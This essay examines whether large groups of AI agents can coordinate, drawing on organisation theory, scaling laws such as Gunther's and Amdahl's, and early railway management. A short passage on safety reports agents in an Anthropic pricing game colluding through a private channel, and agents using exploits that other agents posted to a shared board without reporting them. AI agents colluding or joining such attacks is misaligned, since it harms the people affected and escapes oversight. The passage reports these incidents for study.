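# Coordinating many AI agents at scale: the comparison with large organisations

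## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or editing files, over many steps to reach a goal. Developers now run agents in groups of a handful to about ten thousand, and how well a group performs depends heavily on the job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two jobs near opposite extremes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. An agent that missed a flaw did not harm any other agent's search. The company also had groups of up to 80 agents build a single computer game, in which each agent's code had to fit code that the others were writing at the same time. The older models proposed hundreds of changes, few of which went into the game.

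Many researchers hold that work like the game is an unsolved problem for large groups of agents. They argue this partly by comparing such groups with large human organisations, which spend a great deal of effort on coordination. If people need so many managers, meetings and procedures, they argue, agents will need something similar. How far the comparison holds is disputed, and the dispute depends on what a few terms mean.

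### Agents in groups

A multi-agent system consists of several agents working in the same environment or on the same task. In a common design, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a swarm, many agents communicate with one another without a person assigning each task. According to Anthropic, current models work together efficiently when they can treat another agent as a kind of tool that takes a well-defined request and returns a well-defined result, but they have difficulty dealing with other agents as long-lived peers with goals of their own and no clear rank.

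Communicating with other agents uses an agent's resources, though these differ somewhat from the ones a person uses. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a longer one, and researchers count tokens to measure how much computation a job takes. A model also has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Each message from another agent uses tokens and takes up room in the window that the work could have used. An agent that reads no messages saves both, but it discovers other agents' changes only when its own code stops working.

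### Coordination and the kinds of dependence

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994), a survey spanning economics, computer science, organisation theory and biology, defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". The definition is deliberately broad and is compatible with most of this literature. It usefully implies that activities that do not depend on one another need no coordination.

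Malone and Crowston sort dependencies by type and list ways of managing each. When activities compete for a scarce resource, a queue, a budget, a manager's decision or an auction can settle who gets it. When one activity produces what another consumes, the product has to be finished on time, reach the consumer and be usable when it arrives, so people use sequencing, stock control and common standards. Activities that must, or must not, happen at the same time need a schedule. Somebody also has to break the overall goal into subtasks. Agents building a game run into most of these problems within the hour. For example, the game's shop cannot sell a sword until some agent has settled how the program stores a player's belongings.

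Coordination cost is the time, money or computation a group spends on aligning its work rather than doing it. A decomposable task splits into parts that workers can do with little exchange between them, so its coordination cost stays low.

Not all dependencies are equally troublesome, and for a ranking most writers go back to the sociologist James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). Thompson distinguished three patterns, which Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, define by the flow of work between units:

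- In pooled interdependence no work passes between the units and their contributions only add up. The branches of a bank are like this, and so, nearly, were the 45 agents hunting for flaws.
- In sequential interdependence one unit's output is the next one's input. A parts factory feeds an assembly plant, or one agent writes a specification and another writes code from it.
- In reciprocal interdependence each unit's output comes back to it by way of the others. Thompson's example was an airline, where maintenance hands over aircraft that are ready to fly and flight operations hand them back in need of maintenance. Much of the game was of this kind, because one agent's change alters what the others must write, and their code alters what the first agent has to do next.

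The ranking places reciprocal work above sequential work, and sequential above pooled, without measuring how much more interdependent each is than the next. Victor and Blackburn repeat earlier critics' question of whether three pooled dependencies amount to more or less than one reciprocal dependency. They propose looking at what each party stands to gain or lose. In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager must both decide on an order from an unknown customer. The sales manager earns by volume, so that manager's result depends entirely on whether the credit manager approves. The credit manager fears a bad debt whatever the sales manager does, but also gains something if the two decide alike. Victor and Blackburn's index runs from 0, where a unit controls all its own outcomes, to 1, where others control them or they depend on matching what others do. The sales manager scores 1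 and the credit manager much less. Dependence can therefore be unequal, which a single label for the pair would hide.

Thompson matched a method of coordination to each pattern. *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) summarises the classic view that pooled work needs only rules and procedures that everyone follows, while reciprocal work needs feedback and mutual adjustment. Sequential work falls between the two and runs on schedules. The pattern of dependence also affects where an organisation draws its internal boundaries. According to the list of Thompson's claims in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organisations group positions to keep coordination costs down. They first put reciprocally dependent positions together in small groups with some autonomy, then group the sequentially dependent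 ones, and deal with the rest by standard rules. Committees, task forces and people in liaison posts handle any dependence that still crosses the boundaries.

All of this is easier if someone knows the dependencies beforehand. Jay Galbraith, another organisation theorist, made that point central to *Organization Design* (1974). Galbraith argued that the more uncertain a task is, the more information decision-makers have to process during the work to reach a given level of performance. When planners understand a job completely, they can settle who does what in advance, and little communication is needed afterwards. Each surprise is an exception that someone has to refer to a manager, and too many exceptions overload the hierarchy. An organisation can then reduce its need for information by making tasks more self-contained or by accepting slack, such as later deadlines. Or it can increase its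 capacity to handle information through better reporting systems or direct contact between departments.

Raveendran and colleagues think that uncertainty about the structure of a task is now the usual case. The classic studies assumed that managers could understand that structure well enough to design the organisation before the work began. In much present-day work they cannot, and employees design part of the organisation as they go. In software, for example, many of the dependencies in a program arise only when someone writes it.

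### The argument, step by step

The case for expecting trouble from large groups of agents runs roughly as follows.

1. Large pieces of interdependent work need coordination.
2. The cost of coordination rises with the number of workers, with the degree of interdependence and with the speed at which the work changes.
3. Human organisations met this cost with hierarchy, rules, schedules and liaison roles.
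4. AI agents that share an interdependent task face the same dependencies.
5. AI agents lack coordination mechanisms that anyone has shown to work at scale.

These premises are supposed to show that coordinating agents at scale is an unsolved problem, and that more agents or smarter ones will not be enough to solve it.

Given the definition of coordination, step 1 is true almost by wording. Its factual content is the assumption that the large jobs people care about are interdependent and that nobody can redivide them into separate pieces. Step 2 is empirical and can be measured in both teams of people and machines. In the blog post *The coming coordination calamity* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein gives the example of a climate simulation on a supercomputer. Each processor handles one patch of the globe but has to exchange data with its neighbours at the edges, and sending data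 over a network is far slower than reading local memory. Hochstein then turns to the meetings that slow down big companies, and finally to engineers who now manage several coding agents at once. The points about supercomputers and companies are observations. The prediction that these engineers will spend more of their time on coordination is a plausible extrapolation from them.

Step 3 is a historical claim. The hierarchies and liaison posts in large firms show that these were a workable way to coordinate people, but not that they were the only way. Thompson's theory is also weaker support than its fame suggests. Miner points out in *Sociological Open Systems Theory* that Thompson's propositions are conceptual, whereas James March and Herbert Simon based those in *Organizations* (1958) on the empirical research then available.

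Step 4 is partly observation and partly analogy. The dependencies come from the task, so two incompatible edits to the same line of code will clash whether people or agents made them. But the inference that the same dependencies create the same coordination overhead relies on an analogy. Step 5 is a claim about the state of the art, which can go out of date in months.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5, where it needs the problems of human organisations to come from the size and shape of the work. If they come instead from the people, who read slowly, forget, and want promotion, then agents might avoid many of them. In 1994, Malone and Crowston called this one of the most important differences between human and computer systems, because incentives, motivations and emotions matter far more in human systems, while a programmer usually controls the incentives of a program module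 completely. That control may not extend to language models, whose dispositions are not written line by line. Anthropic adds that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, and that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will, so the assumptions behind successful human coordination do not obviously carry over. Agents may therefore avoid some of the problems of human organisations, but the remedies that work for humans may not help them with the problems they do have.

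### The analogy in AI research

The comparison is much older than language models. In *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems* (1981), Mark Fox proposed that designers treat a computer system spread over many processors as an organisation and use organisation theory to decide how to structure it. Malone and Crowston cite Fox among several observers who had noticed that computational processes interact in some of the ways people do.

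By the late 1990s researchers had practical experience to compare with the analogy, all of it with small groups of agents. Lesser (1998), in *Reflections on the Nature of Multi-Agent Coordination and Its Implications*, looks back on 25 years of building such systems. One of the earliest was a version of the speech-recognition program Hearsay-II with three agents, each interpreting an overlapping fragment of speech. The agents sent one another tentative results, and wrong ones led the recipients to do useless work. They also rederived results that another agent already had, and sent information too late to matter. Lesser traces all these failures to the agents' lack of information about what the others had done, were doing or planned to do next. So even three agents were enough to produce problems familiar from human organisations, and missing information alone caused them.

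Lesser expected that agents in systems of hundreds or thousands would have to form teams and organisations to limit computation. If agents negotiate afresh each time over who will supply a given result and when, every agent has to gather information about all the others. A standing role, under which one particular agent always delivers that result by a certain time, removes most of this work. Standing roles are rigid, however, so agents also need a way to notice when the assumptions behind a role no longer hold. Lesser also thought that in some situations the effort of elaborate coordination outweighs the benefit of removing incoherence. He acknowledged that tests had covered only isolated components, a few example tasks and small groups, and that it was an open question whether a large organisation could be built by adapting the patterns of small groups.

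Durfee (2001), in *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies*, tried to say what "large" should mean, and concluded that numbers are only one of the ways in which a coordination strategy can come under stress. He picks out nine:

| What comes under stress | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The agents | how many there are; how much they differ; how versatile, and so how hard to predict, each one is |
| The task and its setting | how much the agents' choices affect one another; how fast things change; how widely tasks and information are scattered |
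| The result | how good it must be; how well it must survive surprises; how little the coordination itself may cost |

The number of agents can be enough to make coordination hard. If each of *n* agents can choose among *b* actions, and every choice may affect every other agent, there are *b*<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to consider. With three options each, ten agents face about 59,000 combinations and twenty face about 3.5 billion. Dividing the search among the agents hardly helps, because it only divides the total by *n*. This is a worst case, and real designs avoid it by having each agent affect only a few others, but they usually have to sacrifice something. The strategies that Durfee found for very large populations, many of them modelled on insects, rely on simple agents that are much alike and interact little, and they aim only for acceptable performance on average. By contrast, eighty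 language-model agents writing one game are versatile, their choices affect one another heavily and the code changes by the minute, though the agents do resemble one another when they all run on the same model.

Durfee also doubted that any one strategy could work well in all circumstances. If one existed, the argument goes, human societies would have adopted it in place of their mix of corporations, governments, markets, committees and mailing lists. This applies the organisational analogy directly, drawing a conclusion about software from the variety of human institutions. The inference is suggestive, but it depends on the assumption that machines cannot find or use a strategy that people could not.

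### What "unsolved" can mean

Some people who call coordination at scale unsolved mean that there is no general method one could trust to work for a large group of agents on any interdependent job. That is probably true, but human coordination is also unsolved by this standard, and companies still function without such a method.

Others mean that no theory predicts what will work. Given a task, a model and a number of agents, nobody can calculate in advance whether an orchestrator will outperform a swarm, or at what size either will break down. Malone and Crowston hesitated to use the word "theory" for what they described as "intriguing analogies, scattered results, and partial frameworks". Durfee ended by asking for a quantifiable understanding of how far each strategy can scale. Practice could still improve much without such a theory, since engineers can find what works by trial and error.

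The remaining sense concerns safety. Nobody can guarantee that a group of agents will behave acceptably, even if each agent does so alone. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes an attack in which agents used exploits that other agents had posted to a shared message board. The foundation knew of no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the attack. Here the agents' ability to work together was part of the danger, so progress on coordination in the practical sense may make the safety problem worse.

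Some people think large groups of agents will need designed structure, as large organisations do. Others think capable models learn to organise themselves and need little designed structure. Anthropic offers some support for both views. It reports that assigning roles or a chief executive to its game-building agents made little difference, which supports the second view, but it also concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from stronger intelligence, which supports the first.

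## What models of coordination predict as numbers grow

People who expect trouble from large groups of agents assume that coordination takes more effort as the number of workers grows. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models of how fast that effort grows, and when it barely grows at all. The models apply equally to people, processors and AI agents, provided the right values are known for each. Hardly anybody has measured those values for AI agents, so most of the worked examples use illustrative ones.

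### Links and layers

A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each a possible communication channel. Ten agents make 45 pairs, 80 make 3,160 and 10,000 make 49,995,000. Unused channels add little overhead, but teams of coding agents do seem to use theirs. *When Agents Coordinate* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Destefanis and Aste found messaging overhead growing with the square of team size across 1,902 runs.

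A single coordinator that relays every message needs only one link to each member. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes such a hub for teams of coding agents, because each new specialist adds one relationship instead of many. But all the traffic goes through one agent, and Durfee warned in *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies* that a central coordinator can quickly degrade when there are more interactions than it can process. If 10,000 agents each send the hub one 200-token message an hour, the hub must read two million tokens an hour, in addition to writing any replies.

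A hierarchy spreads that load. With a span of control of 10 (ten subordinates per superior), 10,000 workers need 1,000 first-line managers, 100 above them, then 10, then one at the top, or 1,111 in all. That is about one manager for every nine workers, and the ratio hardly changes as the organisation grows, so the number of managers does not by itself limit its size. The distance messages travel is the bigger problem, because a message between workers in different main branches climbs four levels and comes down four. If each of these eight transmissions preserves 95% of the content, about 66% survives.

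Wider spans shorten the path. If each superior has 100 subordinates, 101 managers are enough, and a message passes through 4 transmissions, with about 81% of it surviving. However, a manager with 100 subordinates has less time for each, and if this lowers fidelity to 90% per transmission, the surviving share falls back to 66%. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* examines a related trade-off, between managers' wages and the cost of slow decisions, and concludes that spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy.

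The economist Oliver Williamson based a theory of firm size on this kind of loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote his argument at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one experiment, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl became recognisably a cat. A firm passes reports up such a chain and orders down it, and Williamson assumed that the losses multiply from level to level.

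Suppose each level carries out a fraction *f* of what the level above intends, and each manager has *s* subordinates. In a firm with *n* levels, useful output grows as (*fs*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, while the wage bill grows roughly as *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Because *f* is below 1, the wage bill eventually catches up with the value of output, so profit peaks at some number of levels.

Williamson's formula is very sensitive to *f*. Suppose the span is 10, pay rises by half at each level, and each worker's output is worth twice their wage when control is perfect. The most profitable firm then has about 100 workers if *f* is 0.8 and about 10,000 if it is 0.9. At 0.95 it would have 10 billion, more than the world's population. The model therefore gives a good reason to think that a limit exists, but the predicted limit could be almost any size, depending on *f*.

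The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency, because effective monitoring can correct errors along the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That seems too quick, because a worker who can open the original document does not depend on the chain of copies, and software can pass a text through any number of layers without changing a letter. The remaining losses come from summarising and misunderstanding.

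Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a superior and a subordinate exchanging orders and reports over 100 periods, and in eight of ten runs control collapsed suddenly, at an unpredictable moment. Control did not collapse in an earlier version, where the quality of a report was proportional to the quality of the request for it. It collapsed only after they raised that relationship to the power of 1.2. They justify the change with experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. That is reasonable, but their prediction of inevitable failure deserves little weight because it depends on one assumed exponent.

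### Gunther's scalability law

The best-known models of scaling come from parallel computing. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that workers cannot share limits how much faster extra workers can make it. If that part takes 5% of the time one worker would need for the whole job, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Nygard (2018) explains that this part is never quite zero because a job without it would really be several jobs.

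Amdahl's law allows extra workers to be useless but never harmful. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a term that makes them harmful. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, dates the law to a conference paper of 1993 and gives it in this form:

X(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here X(N) is the output of N workers as a multiple of one worker's output. The coefficient *a* stands for contention, the time workers spend queuing for something they share. Coding agents, for example, might queue to merge changes into the common code if only one change can go in at a time. The coefficient *b* stands for what Gunther calls coherency, the delay from bringing separate copies of the same information back into agreement. If one agent renames a function, every agent whose code calls it has to find out and adjust.

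The two terms behave differently because of how they enter the time that a job takes. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derives the law by adding up three pieces of time. Relative to one worker's time, and with a constant factor absorbed into *b*, they are:

1/N + a(N − 1)/N + b(N − 1)

The first piece is the shared-out work, which shrinks as workers join. The second is the waiting, which rises towards a limit of *a*. The third is the exchange of data between pairs of workers, which grows without limit, so at some size it must outweigh any further gain from sharing out the work. Gunther compares this third effect to Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

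Output peaks where N equals the square root of (1 − a)/b. With the illustrative values a = 0.05 and b = 0.0005, the peak comes near 44 workers:

| Workers | Output with waiting only (b = 0) | Output with both costs (b = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| 80 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first workers added. Going from 20 workers to 44 more than doubles the staff but adds only about 15% to output. Output falls slowly at first after the peak, so a manager who went from 44 workers to 80 might not notice that the extra workers were reducing it. At 10,000 workers, the group produces a fifth of what one worker would produce alone.

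Cutting *b* tenfold raises the group size at which output peaks only from 44 to about 138. For output to peak at 10,000 workers, *b* would have to be more than 50,000 times smaller, and even then waiting would limit the group to 20 times one worker's output. For 10,000 workers to produce as much as 1,000 separate ones, *a* would have to be below 0.1 per cent. An operator planning a very large group may therefore have to worry about the merge queue at least as much as about the messages.

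Gunther proved that the law matches a standard queuing model in which machines break down and wait for a single repairman, who takes longer over each repair when the queue is long. The match holds when all the machines break down together. With the same repair times, breakdowns that were spread out would slow the work less. The law also counts only the amount of work done, which is the wrong measure if a group of agents writes a lot of code that does not fit together.

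Colyer's *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* advises leaders of growing organisations to involve as few people as possible in each decision. In Gunther's terms, this means fewer pairs of people have to agree.

### Speed and stale information

Gunther's coherency term is the price of keeping everyone up to date. A separate calculation shows how quickly a group falls out of date when news travels slowly. Suppose N other agents each change the shared work *r* times an hour, and news of a change takes *d* hours to reach an agent. At any moment there are on average Nrd changes that the agent has not yet heard about. The chance that there is at least one, so that the agent's information is stale, is

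1 − exp(−Nrd)

Suppose, again for illustration, that each agent makes a change every two hours (r = 0.5) and news of a change takes six minutes to reach the other agents (d = 0.1). With 2 other agents, an agent's information is stale about 10% of the time. With 20 it is stale about 63% of the time, and with 80 about 98%, when the agent is missing four changes on average.

The formula assumes that changes occur independently at a steady average rate, that news of every change takes equally long to arrive, and that every change matters to every agent. In practice, changes come in bursts, and an agent can shorten the delay by checking for news just before it edits. The assumption that every change matters to every agent is the least realistic, and the result depends heavily on it.

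*r* and *d* enter the formula only as a product, so working faster does not help by itself. If a group of agents makes changes ten times as often as a human team, and news of those changes also travels ten times as fast, the agents are out of date as often as the humans. If their work speeds up more than their communication does, they are out of date more often. To keep 80 agents at the 10% level, news would have to arrive in about nine seconds. For 10,000 agents, it would have to arrive in less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for a language model to read anything. The other way to reach 10%, which works for any number of agents, is to arrange the work so that each agent depends on only about two others.

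Agents can also collide by choosing the same piece of work. *AgentRoom* (2026), which describes a shared workspace for coding agents, models the chance that two of N agents pick the same file from a pool of candidates. This is the birthday problem, and the chance rises faster with N than most people expect. If 20 agents choose independently and evenly among 100 files, at least two of them pick the same one about 87% of the time. With 80 agents and 1,000 files, it is 96%. Collisions are probably more likely among real agents, since those that read the same task description tend to choose the same files. *AgentRoom*'s simple remedy is to have each agent claim a file before working on it and have the system refuse a second claim.

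Better methods of sharing updates can also reduce the number of tokens agents use to keep up to date. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, considers five agents that work for fifty steps with a shared plan of 8,192 tokens. A system that sends every agent the full plan at every step uses 2,048,000 tokens, mostly to repeat text that has not changed. Parakhin borrows a method from computer hardware, in which a processor that changes a piece of data marks the other processors' copies as invalid, and they fetch the new version only if they need it. If the plan changes five times, the agents fetch at most 30 copies instead of 250. The protocol also limits how many steps an agent may go on using an old copy. In Parakhin's simulations, the method saved between 84% and 95% of the tokens, depending on how often the documents changed. The simulations did not involve language models doing real work,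 and the saving depends on agents fetching documents on demand. But the results suggest that some of the overhead that seems inherent to coordination comes from wasteful design.

### How groups can escape the costs

All these models give pessimistic predictions once everyone's work affects everyone else's. Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems are seldom like that. Most are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour.

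Simon's example was a well-insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour needs to know about the other cubicles in its room but can ignore the rest of the building.

Near-decomposability reduces the number of pairs that need to communicate. For example, 10,000 agents could form teams of ten, with one representative from each team joining a group of ten representatives, and so on up to a single group at the top. If everyone talks to everyone within each group, there are 1,111 groups with 45 pairs each, or 49,995 pairs in total, a thousandth of the number in the undivided group.

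Gunther's law gives a similar result. With the same illustrative values as before, one undivided group of 80 workers produces 9.9 times one worker's output. Eight separate teams of ten each produce 6.7 times one worker's output, or about 54 times in total. If the teams affect one another as eight single workers would, the total falls to about 39 times. The gain disappears if all 80 workers still have to wait in the same merge queue, because dividing them into teams does not shorten it.

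Simon also gave a reason to expect such structure in anything that has grown complex. In his example, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker is interrupted. One builds each watch in a single run. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each part, the first completes about 44 watches per million attempts, while the second completes nine in ten of the units he starts. Simon estimated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Agents face a similar problem when they have to abandon a large change to shared code because someone else's change was merged first.

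The parable shows why a designer would want nearly independent parts, but it does not show that every task has them. However a group divides itself into teams, if one team's work depends strongly on another's, the teams have to communicate or they will produce parts that do not fit together. Rules can settle some of these dependencies without communication. Durfee gives the example of traffic laws, which let drivers avoid one another without talking. Similarly, a fixed format for saved games would let two agents each write code to load them without consulting each other.

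Gunther's law leaves out the benefit of specialisation. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy weighed this benefit against the cost of coordination in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In their model, the members of a team divide up a set of tasks that are all necessary for the product. In a larger team, each member has fewer tasks and can become better at them, but the team costs more to coordinate. The best size is where adding one more specialist raises output per member by as much as it raises the cost of coordination per member.

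In a simple version of this trade-off, each member of a team of *n* produces √*n* and loses *cn* of that output to coordination, where *c* measures how hard coordination is. Net output per member is highest when the team has 1/(4*c*²) members, which is 100 for *c* = 0.05 and 400 for *c* = 0.025. Halving the difficulty of coordination therefore quadruples the best size in this illustration. This is a far stronger response than in Gunther's law, where the best size grows only with the square root of the improvement, because each extra member now also makes the others more productive.

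Becker and Murphy thought that coordination costs usually limit specialisation before the size of the market does. They pointed out that a large city has many doctors in the same specialty, who could specialise further if demand were the only constraint. They also argued that growing knowledge raises the return to specialisation and so makes larger teams worthwhile. On this view, better workers can justify more coordination, even when the cost of each unit of coordination stays the same.

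*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same reasoning to agents. Production costs fall as agents specialise, communication costs rise with up to the square of the number of agents, and the best number is the one with the lowest total cost. In the paper's example, dividing a report among a retriever, an extractor and other specialists is cheaper than having a few generalists write it, until the cost of messages between the specialists cancels the saving. However, the paper assumes that specialisation lowers production costs. Human specialists improve through years of practice, but copies of one model all start with the same skills, so the gain has to come from something else, such as a context window that holds only what one role needs.

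Users can also avoid the limit in Amdahl's law by giving a large group a larger job. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with bigger computers tend to solve bigger problems. If the part that workers cannot share stays the same while the rest grows with their number, 200 workers with a 5% unshared part do about 190 times the work of one. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) applies this point to coding agents. The reasoning fits jobs such as searching more projects for security flaws better than it fits adding features to a single program, because new features have to work with the old ones and Gustafson's formula leaves out the work of keeping the parts consistent.

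### The difficulty of optimal plans

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied agents that share one goal but each see only part of the situation. Each agent must choose its actions from its own observations, over a limited number of steps. The researchers proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, and so computationally very hard, even for two agents.

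NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's size. This limit is proved, whereas many statements about hard problems rest on unproved conjectures.

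Even a small planning problem has a very large number of possible plans. If an agent has two possible actions at each step and makes one of two possible observations between steps, it can have any of 31 observation histories over five steps. A plan has to name an action for each history, so there are 2<sup>31</sup> plans, or about 2 billion, for one agent and about 4.6 billion billion combinations for two. With ten steps, the number of plans for a single agent has 308 digits. If communication were instant and used no resources, the agents could share everything they saw and plan as a single agent with a partial view. That problem is also hard, though theorists believe it is easier. Much of the extra difficulty comes from each agent having to allow for what the others may have seen.

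This result concerns finding the best possible plan in the worst cases, so it does not prove that large groups cannot coordinate. Durfee noted that a coordinated plan that avoids conflicts, or eventually reaches the goal, is often enough. However, Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that guaranteeing a plan close to the best is just as hard in the worst case as finding the best one. Neither result rules out agents finding good plans for the tasks people actually give them, which tend to have the kind of structure that Simon described, but nobody can guarantee that they will do so for every task.

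### The missing numbers

The models agree fairly well on what matters: how much of the work people or agents must do one at a time, how many others each one depends on, and how fast news travels relative to the pace of the work. They cannot provide values for these quantities for AI agents. Gunther says that *a* and *b* must come from fitting the law to at least half a dozen measurements, and that the fitted values do not show what an engineer should repair.

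Such measurements are scarce. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents and left Gunther's to future work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* reports that its experiments could not isolate the exact overhead of coordination. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on exam questions rose and then fell as agents were added, with a peak at around four. The curve has the shape that Gunther's law predicts, but the law does not describe accuracy.

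Other studies measure quantities close to those the models need. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a two-parameter law to groups of agents and uses it to estimate how many contribute independent evidence. This is useful when agents answer the same question separately, but much less so when they build on one another's work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found conflicting text in about 20% of pairs of overlapping changes when the same coding agent made both, and in about 42% when different agents did. A modeller would still need to know how long each conflict takes to resolve.

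Small experiments cannot easily provide an estimate of *b*. With the illustrative values used above, a team of five produces 4.13 times one worker's output, compared with 4.17 times if *b* were zero. The difference is only 1%, even though output peaks at a group size of 44 in the first case and never peaks in the second. Variation between runs would hide a difference that small. He et al. cite a study in which token use varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task. Estimating *b* for a group of a thousand agents requires testing groups of at least dozens, and probably hundreds, on the kind of task in question, and repeating the tests when a new AI model comes out.

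## What railways and large software projects show about scale

The claim that large groups need designed structure rests partly on histories like those of railways in the 1840s and software projects in the 1960s, though nobody has fitted Gunther's law to a railway. These railways and projects grew so fast that they ran into trouble within a few years, and some of their managers wrote down what went wrong and what they did about it.

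Early American railways are the more useful case because their trains were fast and depended closely on one another. Canal boats moved at walking pace and could pass each other, so the states and companies that built canals rarely ran the boats. Most railways had a single track for both directions, and trains could pass only at a siding. If one train was late, the train coming the other way had to wait for it and was then late to meet the next one.

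### A collision on the Western Railroad

The Western Railroad ran from Worcester, Massachusetts, over the Berkshire Hills towards Albany, New York. It formed most of a 200-mile route from Boston to the Hudson River, according to Bliss's *Historical Memoir of the Western Railroad*. Twain's Geography's *Western RR* records that the mountain sections began to open in May 1841, so the staff were still new to much of the line that autumn. On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains collided head-on. Wikipedia's *List of rail accidents (before 1880)* reports that the collision killed a conductor and a passenger and injured seventeen passengers.

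The Western responded by splitting its line into fixed divisions, putting the duties of each post in writing and laying down who reported to whom. The business historian Alfred Chandler regarded this as the first structure of its kind in an American company. His book *The Visible Hand* (1977) is the standard account of how salaried managers came to run American business. Futureblind's *Book Notes* sums up his explanation as railways being first "because they had to be", since no business before them had needed many salaried managers and carefully defined lines of responsibility.

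The Western was not a big employer. Chandler (1965), in *The Railroads*, puts its payroll in 1850 at $175,000, enough to pay about 560 people a dollar a day. The largest steamboat line on the western rivers rarely cost more than that to run for a year, and most such lines were cooperative arrangements between boat owners, without central management. The comparison is rough because it sets a payroll against a total budget, and a railway also had far more money tied up in its track. But it suggests that the size of the business did not force the Western to organise. A more likely reason is that trains, unlike steamboats, could not steer around one another.

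### Fifty miles and five hundred

By the mid-1850s the New York and Erie Railroad had nearly 500 miles of track and more than 4,000 employees. Daniel McCallum, who took charge of its operations in 1854, compared it with a fifty-mile railway in his 1855 report to the stockholders. The superintendent of a short road can be out on the line almost constantly and settle questions as soon as they come up, and "each person is personally known to him". Even a poor system may work well enough there, but McCallum wrote that the same system would be "entirely inadequate" on a road of five hundred miles.

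McCallum's remark about knowing everyone resembles the popular claim that a person can maintain relationships with about 150 others, but he listed it alongside distance and the speed of decisions and did not separate their effects.

McCallum was trying to explain why long railways cost more per mile to operate than short ones, and why several of the largest were in financial distress while small ones made money. Investors might have expected the opposite, because a bigger business can spread its fixed costs more widely. McCallum argued that the long railways did worse because they lacked a proper system of management, not because of their length.

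This gives only limited support to pessimists about scale. McCallum thought that informal management fails on a long railway, but also that a good enough system would remove the extra cost per mile. If he was right, that extra cost was a temporary result of bad organisation. He had an interest in saying so, since he was asking the stockholders to trust his own system.

His solution is famous for its organisation chart, dated 1855, which the historian Caitlin Rosenthal (2013) describes in *Big data in the age of the telegraph*. The chart looks like a tree, with the board of directors as the roots, McCallum and his chief officers as the trunk, and the railway's divisions and departments as the branches. Each of five divisional superintendents looked after two smaller branches, a straight one for tracks and stations and a winding one for the crews and labourers who moved along them. The superintendents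 had authority over day-to-day scheduling because they were closer to the trains and had the best information about them.

McCallum required hourly, daily and monthly reports, and the telegraph made the hourly ones possible. He used the reports to calculate figures such as the cost of moving a ton one mile and the average load per car, which let the board compare routes. Rosenthal stresses that McCallum lacked usable information. The telegraph already brought in more news of delays and accidents than headquarters could act on.

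Hourly reports were too slow to prevent collisions, since two trains ten miles apart, each travelling towards the other at 20 miles an hour, would meet in fifteen minutes. The telegraph could reach stations but not moving trains, so railways relied on timetables and written train orders. These could name a station where two trains would pass and forbid either to go on until the other had arrived. Railways used standing rules and orders for dangers that arose within minutes, while superintendents handled delays that lasted hours and the board handled problems that showed up over months. McCallum left urgent decisions to people with fresh information because, as in the earlier staleness calculation, news took time to reach New York.

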